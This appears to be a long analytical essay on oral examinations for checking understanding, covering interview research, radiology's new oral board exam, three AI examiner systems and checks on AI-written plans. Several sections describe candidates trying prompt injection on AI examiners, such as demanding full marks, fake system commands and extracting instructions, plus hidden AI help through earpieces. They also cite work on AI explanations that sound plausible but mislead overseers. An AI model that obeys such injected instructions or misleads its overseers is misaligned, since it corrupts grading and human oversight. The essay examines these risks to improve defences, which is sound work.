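The best argument for structure comes from job interviews, where researchers can check years later whether the interviewer was right. In 2022 the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues revised the standard estimates of how well hiring methods predict job performance. The older estimates were correlations of 0.51 for structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions and the interviewer uses a rating scale, and 0.38 for unstructured ones. Employers only see how well the people they hired perform, which can make a hiring method look less accurate than it is. Sackett's team argued that earlier researchers had corrected too much for this. Their revised figures are 0.42 and 0.19, so structured interviews explain about 18% of the variance in performance and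 unstructured ones about 4%.

A natural experiment at a Texas medical school supports the same conclusion. Dana and colleagues recount that in 1979 the state legislature made the school admit 50 more students, whom it had already rejected largely on the basis of unstructured interviews. By the end of their first year after medical school, these students had done about as well as those the school had initially chosen.

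This evidence only partly applies to questioning about a plan. Interviewers who choose their own questions may chat about the applicant's hobbies, but even a mediocre examiner will ask about the plan. Structured interviews also differ from unstructured ones in several ways, so their success may not come from fixing the follow-ups.

Davis and Karunathilake nevertheless recommend asking all candidates the same questions. They cite an Israeli oral exam with five standard questions, which had a reliability of 0.64, and a Canadian one with specified answers and a marking scheme, which reached 0.75. A script also lets an expert write the follow-ups once for many weaker examiners to use.

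But candidates can rehearse for a script. If the hospital asks every reviewer of the database plan the same twelve questions, reviewers can memorize answers for the oral exam, as they could for the old quiz. A branching script would be harder to memorize, but the hospital would have to write a new one for every plan.

As a compromise, an expert could script the opening questions and remind the examiner of the kinds of follow-up to use, leaving only the follow-ups unscripted. This takes less skill than a fully unscripted oral exam, because the examiner improvises only where surprise matters most.

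### Radiology brings back its oral

American radiologists used to finish their training with an oral examination in which they looked at scans and told an examiner what they saw, what it might mean and what to do next. The American Board of Radiology (ABR) held the last of these around 2013, then switched to a computer-based examination. In 2023 it announced that an oral examination would return in 2028.

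In 2022, the board asked residents, teachers and practicing radiologists about its examinations. According to *ABR's New Diagnostic Radiology Oral Exam* (2026), they said multiple-choice questions were a poor way to test whether someone can detect and interpret a finding and explain it to a colleague. They also complained that trainees were working through as many practice questions as possible instead of learning from cases. *Redesign of the American Board of Radiology Diagnostic Radiology Certifying Examination* lists better study habits as one aim of the change.

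Morton's *Challenges ahead as ABR prepares to reinstate oral exams* also lists "exam recalls", questions that candidates remember and pass on, among the concerns that led to the change. But exam recalls don't appear in the board's own summary of the complaints, and other items on Morton's list, such as subjectivity and cost, seem more like reasons for dropping the old oral exam.

The new examination will be semi-structured. Candidates will take it by video from wherever they choose, in seven sessions that each cover one area of radiology with a different examiner. If the sessions last 25 minutes, as in the old oral, they will add up to almost three hours. Every candidate on the same day will get the same cases in the same order, and examiners will mark the answers against a detailed list of points. In one example, a young adult is vomiting and an X-ray shows swollen loops of bowel. The candidate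 should notice a faint dark patch over the groin, ask for a CT scan, recognize a trapped hernia that is cutting off the blood supply, and call a surgeon urgently.

Examiners may ask the candidate to clarify an answer, or redirect them to the main findings or to other possible diagnoses. Redirecting can easily become leading. For example, an examiner who says "have another look at the groin" has done the hardest part of the hernia case for the candidate. The board plans to train all examiners and to coach and monitor new ones. Before each session examiners will go through the day's cases together, and afterward everyone who questioned a candidate must agree on the result.

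Using the same cases for everyone makes the examination fairer but easier to leak. A candidate who finishes in the morning could describe the hernia to a friend who sits it that afternoon, and cases that the board reuses in later years could become recalls again. A candidate at home might also get help from another person or an AI system. Radiology still has an advantage over the hospital, because a board can collect thousands of cases, while each new plan needs its own questions.

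Morton reports a survey in which 76% of program directors supported the return of the oral examination, although only 87 of 262 replied. Those who had taken the old oral were more favorable, just as doctoral examiners tended to prefer the system they knew. The directors' most common worry, which 59% mentioned, was that residents would have left for further training before taking the examination. The board has dealt with much of this worry. According to Anderson, Morgan and Wagner (2025), in *DR Oral Certifying Exam Timing Changes to Start in 2028*, residents who finish in 2028 will be able to take the examination that June, at the end of their residency.

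About half of the directors worried that their teachers had no experience with the format. Around 15,000 radiologists have never taken an oral board examination, and many future examiners will have to come from this group. The programs plan to hold more "hot-seat" sessions, and more than half will offer mock orals. This rehearsal will probably also make the residents better at reading scans.

The most serious objection is that nobody knows whether such examinations identify good doctors. Two emergency physicians wrote in ACEP Now (2021), a magazine for emergency doctors, that 40 years of testing with their specialty's oral had produced no data showing that it could tell safe doctors from unsafe ones. They granted that the oral might be reliable, but a test can be consistently wrong. One reader commented that they had shared these doubts until they became an examiner and saw how carefully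 the board planned and analyzed the examination. That experience is some evidence in the oral's favor, but examiners can misjudge how much an examination tells them, as Dana's interviewers did when they thought they had learned a lot.

Radiology could provide better evidence. New radiologists will take the computer-based examination until 2027 and the oral from 2028, so researchers could compare how often the two groups miss something important on a scan in their first years of practice. The comparison would be imperfect because training and technology will change over the same period, but it would test the examiners' verdicts against radiologists' actual work rather than another examination.

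## What questioning costs, and what AI examiners change

Premise 6 is that the check requires few enough resources to repeat as often as needed. With human examiners, each additional candidate takes more staff time. In one introductory computing course, 21 staff gave each of 628 students two five-minute orals, according to figures from Ellis and colleagues (2026) that Sarne and colleagues cite. This took about 180 staff hours, or about 17 minutes per student. The roughly seven minutes beyond the questioning itself presumably went on scheduling, marking and waiting for the next student.

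Longer conversations take more staff time. Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, cite a course in which examining forty students took twenty hours of a final-exam week. Post and Ferrell, in *Implementing Oral Exams at Scale Using Graduate Student Instructors*, describe oral exams in programming courses of 800 students. At the 15 to 20 minutes per student common in small classes, one round would take 200 to 270 hours. Training and second assessors add to that time in some courses. Melbourne CSHE's *From code to conversation*, a case study from a university teaching center, describes a computing subject in which two assessors examine each student and all assessors train for two hours before each round.

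Examining students in groups is quicker. Barba and Stegner (2026) report in *The Conversational Exam* that they examined 58 students in two days by seeing them in small groups while they wrote code and explained their reasoning. However, students may learn something from each other's answers.

An AI examiner can question any number of students at once, for about a dollar each. The easiest way to judge whether this removes the cost of oral examinations is to look at three systems that universities have used, at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, New York University and the University of Illinois.

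### Questions about a student's own code

Sarne and colleagues ran their system in an operating systems course in spring 2026. Students could use AI assistants to write their programs but then had to answer typed questions about the code.

1. Before the exercise opens, the system generates a pool of topics from the assignment. A topic names some files, something in them to ask about, a difficulty level and what to probe, but it contains no question. Staff delete topics that are unfair or that a student could answer from the instructions alone.
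2. At the examination, the AI examiner reads the student's code, chooses between two topics of medium difficulty and writes a question about particular lines, which the screen highlights.
3. The student types an answer, and the examiner scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more makes the next question harder, 2.5 or less makes it easier, and anything in between keeps the level the same.
4. After three questions, or when 16 minutes run out, a second AI system called the Grader marks the transcript. It has no direct access to the code.
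5. A third, the Code Reviewer, marks the code without seeing the transcript. The oral score counts for three-quarters of the final grade and the code score for the rest.

If a single system marked both the code and the explanation, tidy code could earn a student credit for a poor explanation. The separation isn't complete, because the Grader still receives the lines of code the examiner quoted, the examiner's scores and the Code Reviewer's assessment of whether the code looks machine-written.

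One student had written a program that the operating system could interrupt with signals. The signal handler, the function that ran at each interruption, was empty, and the program printed its messages later. The examiner asked, "Why not print the distraction outcome directly inside the signal handler?" The student replied that this would make it impossible to keep track of the waiting signals, and that it was "not maintainable ugly and would waste space". The examiner gave the answer a 3. The student had given practical reasons but missed the main one, which is that the usual printing function isn't safe to call inside the handler, since the signal may arrive while the program is already printing.

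The next question was about a different program. The student scored 4 on it, then 5 on a hard question about the signals, and finished with 91, against a median of 88. The examiner never went back to the missing reason. A human examiner might have asked what would happen if a signal arrived halfway through printing a line, and found out whether the student didn't know the reason or just hadn't mentioned it. In the Bar-Ilan system, each score helps set the difficulty of the next question, but the system grades any real attempt at an answer and moves on, so it is more a test of unscripted questions than of follow-ups.

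The system examined 247 students in 546 sittings, and the AI models cost at most $1.37 per sitting. A human asking questions for the same 16 minutes each time would have needed about 146 hours, not counting time spent reading code or marking. Including the time to build it, the AI system took more than 130 hours of human work for the first semester. Building it took about 80 hours, a teaching assistant spent about 40 hours running it, checking the topics took two to three hours for each of the three exercises, and the instructor spent about six hours reviewing recordings. The system saves more time when the course runs again, or when it has 2,000 students instead of 247, because checking the topics takes just as long for either number.

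This matters to the hospital because each plan is new and may have only one reviewer. Spending two or three hours checking topics is worthwhile for 216 students but not for one reviewer. The hospital could skip the check, but the Bar-Ilan staff deleted about 15% of their topics. If a similar share of the hospital's topics were bad, about 39% of three-question examinations (1 − 0.85³) would include at least one bad topic.

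### Nine sittings for a reliable score

The AI marking was very consistent. Sarne and colleagues had the Grader mark 50 transcripts five more times each, and its scores for the same transcript typically varied by less than two points out of 100. But students' scores in two different examinations correlated at only 0.31. In the Australian intensive-care examination, examiners also agreed closely about each case, but candidates' scores on their two cases correlated at 0.30. Scores on the two five-minute orals in the 628-student course, where people asked the questions, correlated at 0.34.

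If the two Bar-Ilan exercises measure the same thing, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that a reliability of 0.8 would take about nine sittings, or nearly two and a half hours of questions per student. For the whole class, the AI models would cost about $3,000, while a human examiner would need almost 600 hours. The course with 628 students would need about eight of its short orals per student, which would take 720 staff hours in total. The best cost argument for AI examiners is that they make it affordable to hold many short examinations, although they don't make any single one more reliable.

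Nine may be too many, because the exercises were different. A student may have understood one program but not the other, in which case both scores could be right. Sarne and colleagues propose examining the same students twice on the same program, which would show how much of the variation is error. The hospital would have the same question about a reviewer who did well on Monday's plan and badly on Tuesday's.

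The scores seem to measure something about the student, since they correlate with grade averages (0.42) but not with code quality (−0.07). Averaging a student's two oral scores raises the correlation with grades slightly, to 0.47. Among 121 students with complete records, 32 minutes of questioning predicted the rest of a student's grades about as well as a semester's grade in another programming course did.

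Some of this may come from rewarding students for writing more. Students who typed more words got higher scores, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.44 on the three exercises. When Sarne and colleagues adjusted for length, the correlation with grade averages fell from 0.42 to 0.35 on the last exercise. On the first, it fell from 0.32 to 0.22 and was no longer clearly different from zero. Longer answers are often better, so the adjustment may also remove some of the effect of real understanding.

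Students had plenty of opportunity to leak the topics. They sat the examination over several weeks, and on two of the exercises the most common topic came up in 31% of sittings. Yet those who went later scored no higher, and on one exercise they scored slightly lower. This is encouraging for premise 2, because each question was about the student's own code and a friend's answer would not have fitted it. But stronger students may have booked earlier. The hospital's reviewers would also all be reading the same plan, so a leaked question would help them much more.

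### The same mistake 148 times

A file that staff supplied with the third exercise contained a fault, and the Code Reviewer deducted students' points for it in 148 of 216 reviews. After thirteen students appealed, the course added seven points to the code score of everyone affected, worth 1.75 points on the final grade.

A team of human markers might have made this mistake too, but one of them would probably have wondered why so many students had written the same faulty file and mentioned it to the others. The Code Reviewer assessed each submission separately, so it could not detect that the fault was recurring. But the mistake was easy to correct because it was the same for everyone.

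Finding the error also depended on appeals, which students make when their marks are too low. If the Code Reviewer had given 148 students credit for something the staff had written, probably nobody would have complained. Undeserved credit is also the more serious risk for the hospital. A reviewer who is failed unfairly will object, but one who passes without understanding the plan has no reason to and may not even realize it.

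The oral part drew five appeals out of 461 graded results, and all five succeeded. The low appeal rate does not show that the other 456 results were correct.

### A spoken examination at New York University

*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes a final exam conducted by voice AI in a course on managing AI products. The system questioned 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026. One AI agent asked about the student's own project, such as why they had chosen their data, and another discussed a case from the course. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 then each marked the transcript from 0 to 4 on five criteria. Each model revised its marks after reading the other two models' marks and reasons, and a final model used all of this to set the grade.

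Grading with AI models cost about $0.29 per exam in autumn and $0.96 in spring, when a more expensive model set the final grade. (An early estimate in Washington Square News, the student newspaper, was about $0.45.) A $99 monthly subscription covered the spoken part of the exams. A larger course would have to pay for that by the minute, which would bring the cost of a 30-minute exam to about $3.40, compared with $25 for two human graders at $25 an hour each. Writing a new exam and its marking criteria took four to eight hours.

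| | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All three models gave the same mark before reading each other's | 29% | 49% |
| All three gave the same mark afterward | 74% | 86% |
| Examiner's turns that contained several questions at once | 31% | 11% |
| Students who found the questions clear | 33% | 78% |
| Students who found the examiner fair | 33% | 56% |
| Students who found it more stressful than a written exam | 83% | 63% |
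| Students who thought it tested their understanding | 70% | 66% |

After the models discussed their marks, their agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.86 in autumn and from 0.65 to 0.90 in spring, on a scale that corrects for chance and where 0.80 is the usual standard for good agreement. This has the same weakness as agreement between human examiners who confer. A model that reads two others' arguments may change its mark because the arguments are right or because it is outnumbered. Ipeirotis and Rizakos think the models mostly responded to evidence, since the models cited passages from the transcript, but can't rule out that they changed their marks because they were outnumbered.

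Some models also marked more strictly than others, as human examiners do. In autumn, before discussion, Gemini gave an average of 16.3 out of 20 and Claude 13.0. If a university had used only one of these two models, its average grade would have been about three points higher or lower depending on which it chose. All three models marked the same conversation, so their agreement can't show whether a student would have done as well with another case.

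The most common complaint in autumn was that the examiner asked several questions at once. In one turn it asked who the user was, what decision the user would make differently, what the main measure of success was and which other measure might get worse. A student who answers only two of these may have forgotten the rest or may be avoiding them, so the missing answers are less informative. Instructions to ask one question at a time helped only a little. In spring, Ipeirotis and Rizakos added a program that made the model rewrite any turn containing more than one question, and the share of such turns fell by about two-thirds.

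The examiner's failure to choose cases at random matters more for premise 2. The instructions listed eight cases and told the examiner to pick one at random. In the first week it picked the same one, about the property company Zillow's home-buying program, in 6 of 7 examinations. With random choice, the chance of any case coming up that often is about 1 in 5,000. When Ipeirotis and Rizakos removed Zillow from the list, the examiner picked a case about predictive policing in 14 of the next 22 examinations. A student who asked a few friends which case they got could have prepared for the right one. In spring, ordinary software chose the case at random, and no case came up in more than 8 of the 37 examinations.

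If an AI examiner chooses one topic too often, that weakens Ipeirotis and Rizakos's claim that the examination can't leak because the AI system makes up its questions as it goes along. A human examiner can also favor a topic, but that person examines perhaps twenty students, while an AI examiner may examine everyone. The problem is easy to fix once somebody counts how often each topic is chosen, and a hospital should do this from the start.

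The examiner also gave students too little time to think. If a student paused for five seconds, it asked whether they were still there, often just as they were working out an answer. Raising the limit to 15 seconds didn't solve this, and Ipeirotis and Rizakos now plan to use 30. The autumn examiner spoke in a copy of a professor's voice, taken from a conference speech, and students called it condescending. Switching to a calm stock voice ended those complaints.

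The improvement in the surveys is encouraging, but different students answered each time (30 in autumn and 32 in spring) and several things had changed, so the surveys can't show which change helped. Inexperience doesn't explain the stress very well, because all nine respondents who had taken an oral exam before found this one more stressful than a written exam, though nine is a small number. The complaint that adaptive questions are unfair, because everyone should get the same difficulty, became more common in spring. But adapting the questions is also what makes them hard to rehearse for.

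### Credit for the interviewer's ideas

Challen and Zilles tried to make an AI examiner that can't give away the answers. Their system at the University of Illinois examines students by typed chat and has two parts. A hidden evaluator has the marking criteria and model answers, follows the conversation and chooses the next step. The interviewer chats with the student but receives only the evaluator's guidance, such as to ask for more detail or move to the next topic. A student who tricks the interviewer into revealing all its instructions should therefore learn very little.

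Before using it with students, Challen and Zilles tested it on 11 simulated ones, each a language model with instructions about what the student knew and how the student behaved. Language models are trained on text about the Turing test, so a model playing a student who knows nothing about it sometimes gives answers that student couldn't give. They therefore invented a topic, the Korvath Procedure, which supposedly determines whether a simulated ecosystem can sustain itself, so that the models could have no information about it beyond their instructions.

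Six of the simulated students were cheats. One kept asking for the answers and repeating what it got, one confidently made things up, one gave very short replies, one changed the subject, one typed fake system commands, and one tried emotional manipulation. All six got the lowest grade, and the five honest students got the grades their knowledge deserved. Challen and Zilles had revised the system until it gave these grades, so the result is less impressive than it would be on a new set of cheats.

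None of the six had rehearsed, either. They knew nothing about the topic, while a crammer knows many correct answers. The invented topic would be a good way to test whether the examiner can tell rehearsal from understanding. One simulated student could get fifty model answers about the Korvath Procedure, and another a full explanation of how it works. But a capable model might work out the procedure from the fifty answers, as some people would.

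Eleven real students in an AI literacy course made 41 practice attempts, at a median cost of $0.27 per attempt. The system failed to grade one attempt and gave the top grade to 20 of the other 40. When Challen and Zilles later had a different model mark the transcripts, it gave only two the top grade and matched the original grade exactly in 35% of cases. The original model was also stricter when it marked the complete transcripts, so the difference came mainly from marking the conversation in pieces as it happened, rather than from the choice of model.

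The live marking had given students credit for ideas that the interviewer had supplied. Under the marking criteria, a student who explains without help that the Turing test involves an interrogator, a person and a machine gets full credit. One who says so only after the interviewer asks who takes part gets less, and one who just agrees with the interviewer gets none. Challen and Zilles added a simulated student who knew everything but offered only one fact per question. It should have got the second-highest grade at best, but the system gave it the highest. The interviewer didn't have the model answer, but the evaluator that wrote its instructions did. While trying to draw the student out, the evaluator had included terms from the model answer in its guidance, and the interviewer had passed them on.

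Human examiners also give away answers in their questions, as when one asks whether counting records would miss a wrong dose. An AI examination has the advantage of leaving a full transcript, so somebody can check whether the examiner or the student mentioned the dose first. Challen and Zilles now plan to use the marks given during the conversation only to steer it, and to base the grade on a second reading of the whole transcript. If the two readings disagree, an instructor will review the transcript.

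But the criteria are debatable. The simulated student who offered one fact at a time did know the whole topic. A shy reviewer might behave the same way and would still be well suited to approve the plan. It would be fairer to mark down an answer only when the question contained part of it, not just because the examiner had to ask.

The $0.27 also leaves out the recurring cost of testing. Midway through the semester, Challen and Zilles changed the rule for when a conversation should end, which unexpectedly changed the grades of the weaker simulated students. They caught this because they reran the tests before using the new version. Anyone who runs an AI examiner has to repeat the tests whenever the instructions or the underlying model change, and models now change every few months.

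### Interviews that are consistent but still respond to the person

The largest trial of AI questioning comes from hiring. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) worked with a recruitment firm that had received about 70,000 applications for real jobs. The firm randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with a voice AI, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, the main results compare the 53,660 applications assigned to a human or an AI interviewer without a choice.

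According to an earlier version of the study (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), the jobs were entry-level customer service positions in the Philippines. Human and AI interviewers used the same guide, which listed the required topics but let them adapt their follow-ups to the applicant. Of the applicants interviewed by AI, 9.73% got an offer, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by humans, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants interviewed by AI were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. The firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI interviewer would do worse.

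Jabarian and Henkel (2026) attribute the AI interviewer's results to "controlled variance", meaning that its interviews varied less than the recruiters' did but still responded to what each applicant said. This would help with the conflict between premises 2 and 5, since adaptive questions are hard to rehearse for but make results depend on who asks them. Hundreds of human examiners differ in which topics they forget and how hard they press, while one AI examiner can ask people different questions and still press them all equally hard.

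But the difference in the interviews was modest. In the 2025 version, 42% of AI interviews met the researchers' standard for covering enough topics with a natural opening and close, compared with 39% of human ones. Part of the increase in offers may be due to how recruiters scored the interviews. They scored the human interviews they had conducted themselves, and may have been harder on applicants they had met than on those whose AI interviews they only reviewed. Lower standards alone should have produced worse employees, but the 2026 version reports no decline in productivity. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI system were 6% more likely to still be in the job a month later.

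Recruiters also relied more on a separate language test, and less on the interview, when the AI system had asked the questions, so the trial can't show how well the AI interviews would have worked alone. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended.

This is good evidence that an AI system can gather useful information by asking questions, but the questions covered topics such as experience, education and career goals, and applicants didn't have to explain how anything worked. Asking a follow-up about someone's last job requires less knowledge of the subject than asking one about a database log.

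The trial also shows some drawbacks for the people answering. In the 2025 version, 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI system, and technical faults affected 7%. When applicants could choose, however, 78% chose the AI interviewer, and those who did had lower test scores on average. In another hiring experiment, *Better Together* (2025), only about a quarter of the applicants invited to a 30-to-40-minute AI interview completed it. A hospital can require its reviewers to attend, but the interviews still take up their time, and using a cheaper examiner doesn't reduce that time.

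### Hidden help during the examination

The same progress that makes AI examiners possible also gives candidates a new way to cheat. A candidate at home can let a second AI system listen to the examiner and supply the answers through an earpiece. The candidate then has little need to rehearse, and follow-up questions don't help much to catch this, because the second system can answer those too.

The NYU students took their exam wherever they liked and had to record themselves on video. Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge that neither the recording nor the transcript would expose a fluent student who repeated coached answers naturally. They argue that the format still makes cheating harder than an unsupervised essay does. They are probably right, but an organization that relies on the result needs stronger protection against cheating than that.

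Checking answers for signs of help is a weak defense. One of the models that marked the Illinois transcripts flagged, without being asked, that a student's casual messages alternated with polished answers. A more careful student could tell the chatbot writing the answers to use a casual style. A time limit might catch someone who types each question into a chatbot, but it also penalizes people who think slowly or are working in a second language. Ipeirotis and Rizakos will lengthen the permitted silence to 30 seconds, which will give honest students more time to think but also allow time for a hidden helper to reply.

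Controlling the room works better. At Bar-Ilan, students sat at a computer that blocked other programs and the internet, left their belongings in a corner and stayed in view of two cameras. Nobody supervised them, but the instructor watched about five minutes of each hour of recording and found no violations. Checking that much would probably catch a student who used a phone throughout, but if a student used one for only a minute, there was about a 1 in 12 chance that the instructor watched that part of the recording. An earpiece might not be visible on camera.

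Challen and Zilles tested their system as a supervised exam on locked-down university computers. They suggest using unsupervised conversations for practice and supervised ones for grades. One supervisor can watch twenty students for half an hour, or a minute and a half per student, so a large course would still save most of the staff time. The hospital might not. If a colleague has to watch the only reviewer for 16 minutes, the AI examiner spares the hospital from finding an expert but doesn't save any staff time. The hospital could instead use a locked room with cameras, as Bar-Ilan did, or have a person ask the questions face to face.

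Candidates can also attack the AI examiner, for example by typing an instruction to award full marks. The Bar-Ilan system ignores such instructions and reports them to staff. Sarne and colleagues tested this beforehand, but no student tried it. The Illinois system resisted a simulated student who did. These results are weak evidence of how either system would handle a candidate with a strong reason to pass and several months to experiment.

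### No comparison yet with blinded experts

Nobody has yet validated any of the three examination systems against human experts who judge the students without knowing the AI system's results. At Bar-Ilan, two teaching assistants read samples of the questions, answers and scores and found them sound, but no human examiner scored the same students.

At NYU, the instructor and a teaching assistant marked all 36 autumn examinations. The instructor's marks were close to those of the most lenient model. After reading the stricter models' evidence, the instructor accepted most of their lower marks. Perhaps the models had noticed things the instructor had missed, or perhaps three confident explanations with quotations were hard to resist. Blinding would have ruled out the second explanation.

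Challen and Zilles came closest, each marking the same ten transcripts without seeing the AI's grades. Their marks matched exactly on six transcripts, and the two stricter AI markings matched on seven. But ten transcripts is a very small sample, Challen and Zilles had deliberately included cases where the AI markings differed, and one of them had written the criteria.

Re-marking transcripts would test an examiner's scoring but not the questioning. An expert who reads the exchange about the signal handler can judge whether 3 was the right score, but can't know what the student would have said if the examiner had pursued the point. To test the questioning, human experts would have to examine the same students separately on the same work.

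Each student would also need two human examinations, because agreement between AI and human examiners means little without knowing how well two humans agree. The two staff-run orals in the course of 628 students correlated at 0.34. If that is typical, an AI examiner as good as a human would also correlate at only about 0.34 with one. A low correlation would therefore not show that the AI examiner was worse, while a high one might only mean that both gave credit for long, confident answers. A more informative test would be to give the students a new task afterward, such as fixing a fault in their own program without help, and see whether the AI's or the humans' verdicts better predicted the results.

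## Judging answers about a plan the examiner does not fully understand

A university can compare an AI examiner with human experts because somebody there knows the right answers. At the hospital, there may be parts of an AI system's plan that nobody can understand, which casts doubt on premise 4, that the examiner can tell good answers from poor ones.

Suppose the examiner asks how late changes get into the new database, and the reviewer says that the log replays them in the order doctors made them. The examiner has to know how the log works to judge this answer and to see that a good follow-up would be about two doctors who change the same prescription. If the hospital brings in an expert to check the examiner, that expert has to understand the plan too, and somebody would have to check the expert.

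The regress can stop early because an examiner can judge one answer without understanding the whole plan. Arthur couldn't have done Merlin's calculations for a hundred variables, but he could check the last line with a little arithmetic. An examiner needs something in the plan that is as easy to check.

### The explanation, the plan and the hospital

The easiest remedy is to have the AI system explain its plan to both the reviewer and the examiner. Suppose it writes, in a two-page explanation, that doctors can work all night because the log carries their changes across, and that step 4 checks the result before anyone switches over. The explanation leaves out a limit given on page 31 of the plan: the log holds 50,000 changes, and once it is full, each new change overwrites the oldest one. Neither the plan nor the explanation mentions the drug cabinets on the wards, which unlock according to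 the prescriptions in the old database and will still be reading it on Sunday.

| What the examiner wants to find out | Question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reviewer understand the explanation? | Why can doctors keep working during the copying? | The log records their changes, and step 3 applies them to the new database. |
| Does the reviewer understand the plan? | What happens if staff make 60,000 changes before the copying ends? | The first 10,000 are lost, and step 4 misses any that only altered an existing record. |
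| Is the plan good? | What else in the hospital reads the old database? | The drug cabinets do, so somebody has to connect them to the new one. |

If the reviewer and the examiner have both read only the explanation, the reviewer can answer every question about it and the examiner will pass them. A reviewer who also knows what is on page 31 understands the plan but may still approve it without thinking of the cabinets. A pharmacist who has never heard of a change log might do better on a question about the cabinets. If the reviewer says, "The plan doesn't cover that, and I'd have to ask the pharmacy," the examiner should count that as a good answer.

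In *Debate update* (2020), the AI safety researchers Barnes and Christiano argue that a model that recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences should also have to tell people what those consequences are. They warn that when nobody can check the truth, training is likely to reward answers that sound plausible to human supervisors. Supervisors might well rate a smooth two-page explanation that omits the limit on page 31 above an awkward one that includes it.

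### Better judgment or only more confidence

Several experiments have tested whether AI explanations help people judge AI answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people difficult visual puzzles. People got 37% right on their own and 50% after seeing an AI system's answer. Adding an explanation of that answer left accuracy almost unchanged, at 49%, but raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

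In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues asked 320 people to make predictions such as whether a student would pass a course. Those who read an explanation followed the AI system's prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong, so they were no more accurate overall. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI system's answers but no better at telling which were right.

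Explanations don't always raise confidence, though. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they changed neither people's confidence nor their reported reliance on the AI system. Explanations sometimes improve judgment. When Cohen and colleagues used verbal logic questions from the American law school admission test, people who saw the AI system's answer and explanation got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer. But each group had only 20 people, and even with the explanation, people corrected fewer than half of the AI system's mistakes. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12%.

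Explanations may have helped with the logic questions because a reader can check a verbal argument line by line. People also read plans as text, so explanations might help there too. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), explanations made people more accurate at judging AI-written plans, but those plans were for a formal planning problem, where all the rules are written down. At the hospital, a reader can check every line of the explanation and still won't find the limit on the log.

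Showing people more of an AI system's work doesn't reliably help either. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the display of the steps an AI agent took to answer a question on the web. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

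Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people supervise an AI system that wrote programs. People usually noticed a defect when it made a test fail, but when all the tests passed, they often missed it and were still very confident. Many had run only general checks and never produced the evidence that would have revealed the defect.

### Predictions that a test run can check

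An examiner can produce such evidence without fully understanding the plan. The examiner asks where a prescription entered at 2 a.m. will be at 6, writes down the reviewer's answer, then runs the move on a test copy with an invented patient and checks where the prescription is. The examiner needs to know how to start the test and read the result, but not why it comes out as it does. The examiner can check the answer about page 31 the same way, by making 60,000 dummy changes. If the prediction is wrong, either the reviewer misunderstood the plan or the plan doesn't work as written, and the hospital needs to know in both cases.

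Some predictions are too easy to be informative. Researchers have the same problem when they test whether a language model's explanation of its own behavior is useful. They ask an observer to predict what the model will do when the input changes, then compare predictions made with and without the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations helped. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that ordinary explanations didn't help any of five AI observers. Explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped the weaker observers but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. The hospital could make a similar comparison by asking the reviewer and a colleague who hasn't read the plan the same prediction questions. If the colleague also gets a question right, the reviewer's correct answer is only weak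 evidence that the reviewer understands the plan.

The main objection is that somebody still has to think of the right test. Nobody will connect a drug cabinet to the test copy unless they already suspect the cabinets matter. The test system may also differ from the real one, and it can't show whether a tired nurse will notice a wrong dose.

Random checks avoid part of this difficulty. After a test run, software can pick altered records at random and compare them in the two databases. If one change in a thousand gets lost, a comparison of 3,000 random changes has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of finding at least one lost change. The examiner would then discover the weakness in step 4 without having to think of it. This tests only the plan, so to test the reviewer as well, the examiner has to ask the reviewer for a prediction first.

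### Dividing the plan among specialists

If no single examiner understands the whole plan, the hospital can use several. A database administrator could ask the reviewer about the log, a pharmacist about prescriptions and a network engineer about connections, because each could recognize a good answer in their own field.

But parts that work separately can still fail together. Suppose the plan includes a routine network restart at 4 a.m. and copying that runs until 5. The engineer has no objection to the restart, since the network is quietest then, and the administrator has none to the copying, but neither asks how the restart affects the copying. A plan with twelve parts has 66 pairs that could interfere with each other and 220 groups of three.

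Barnes and Christiano found a similar problem in experiments with debates between people. A dishonest debater could make a set of claims that were each correct but misleading as a whole, so an opponent who had to attack a single claim could not find a false one. They solved this by adding a question about whether the claims together supported the conclusion. The hospital could likewise appoint an examiner to ask only how the parts of the plan fit together, though this person would need to know something about every part.

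The specialists could make conflicts easier to spot by listing what each part of the plan needs and what it changes. Even someone who knows nothing about databases can see that "needs the network from 11 p.m. to 5 a.m." conflicts with "stops the network at 4 a.m." This doesn't help with needs that nobody thought to list.

### An AI examiner with the planner's blind spots

An AI examiner can read all forty pages, including page 31, and ask about any pair of parts. But it may overlook the same things as the AI system that wrote the plan. The planner has presumably corrected the flaws it noticed, so the examiner should be judged by how many of the remaining ones it finds. Suppose it misses 10% of all flaws but 60% of those that the planner missed. It would do well on a general test and still miss most of the flaws left in this plan.

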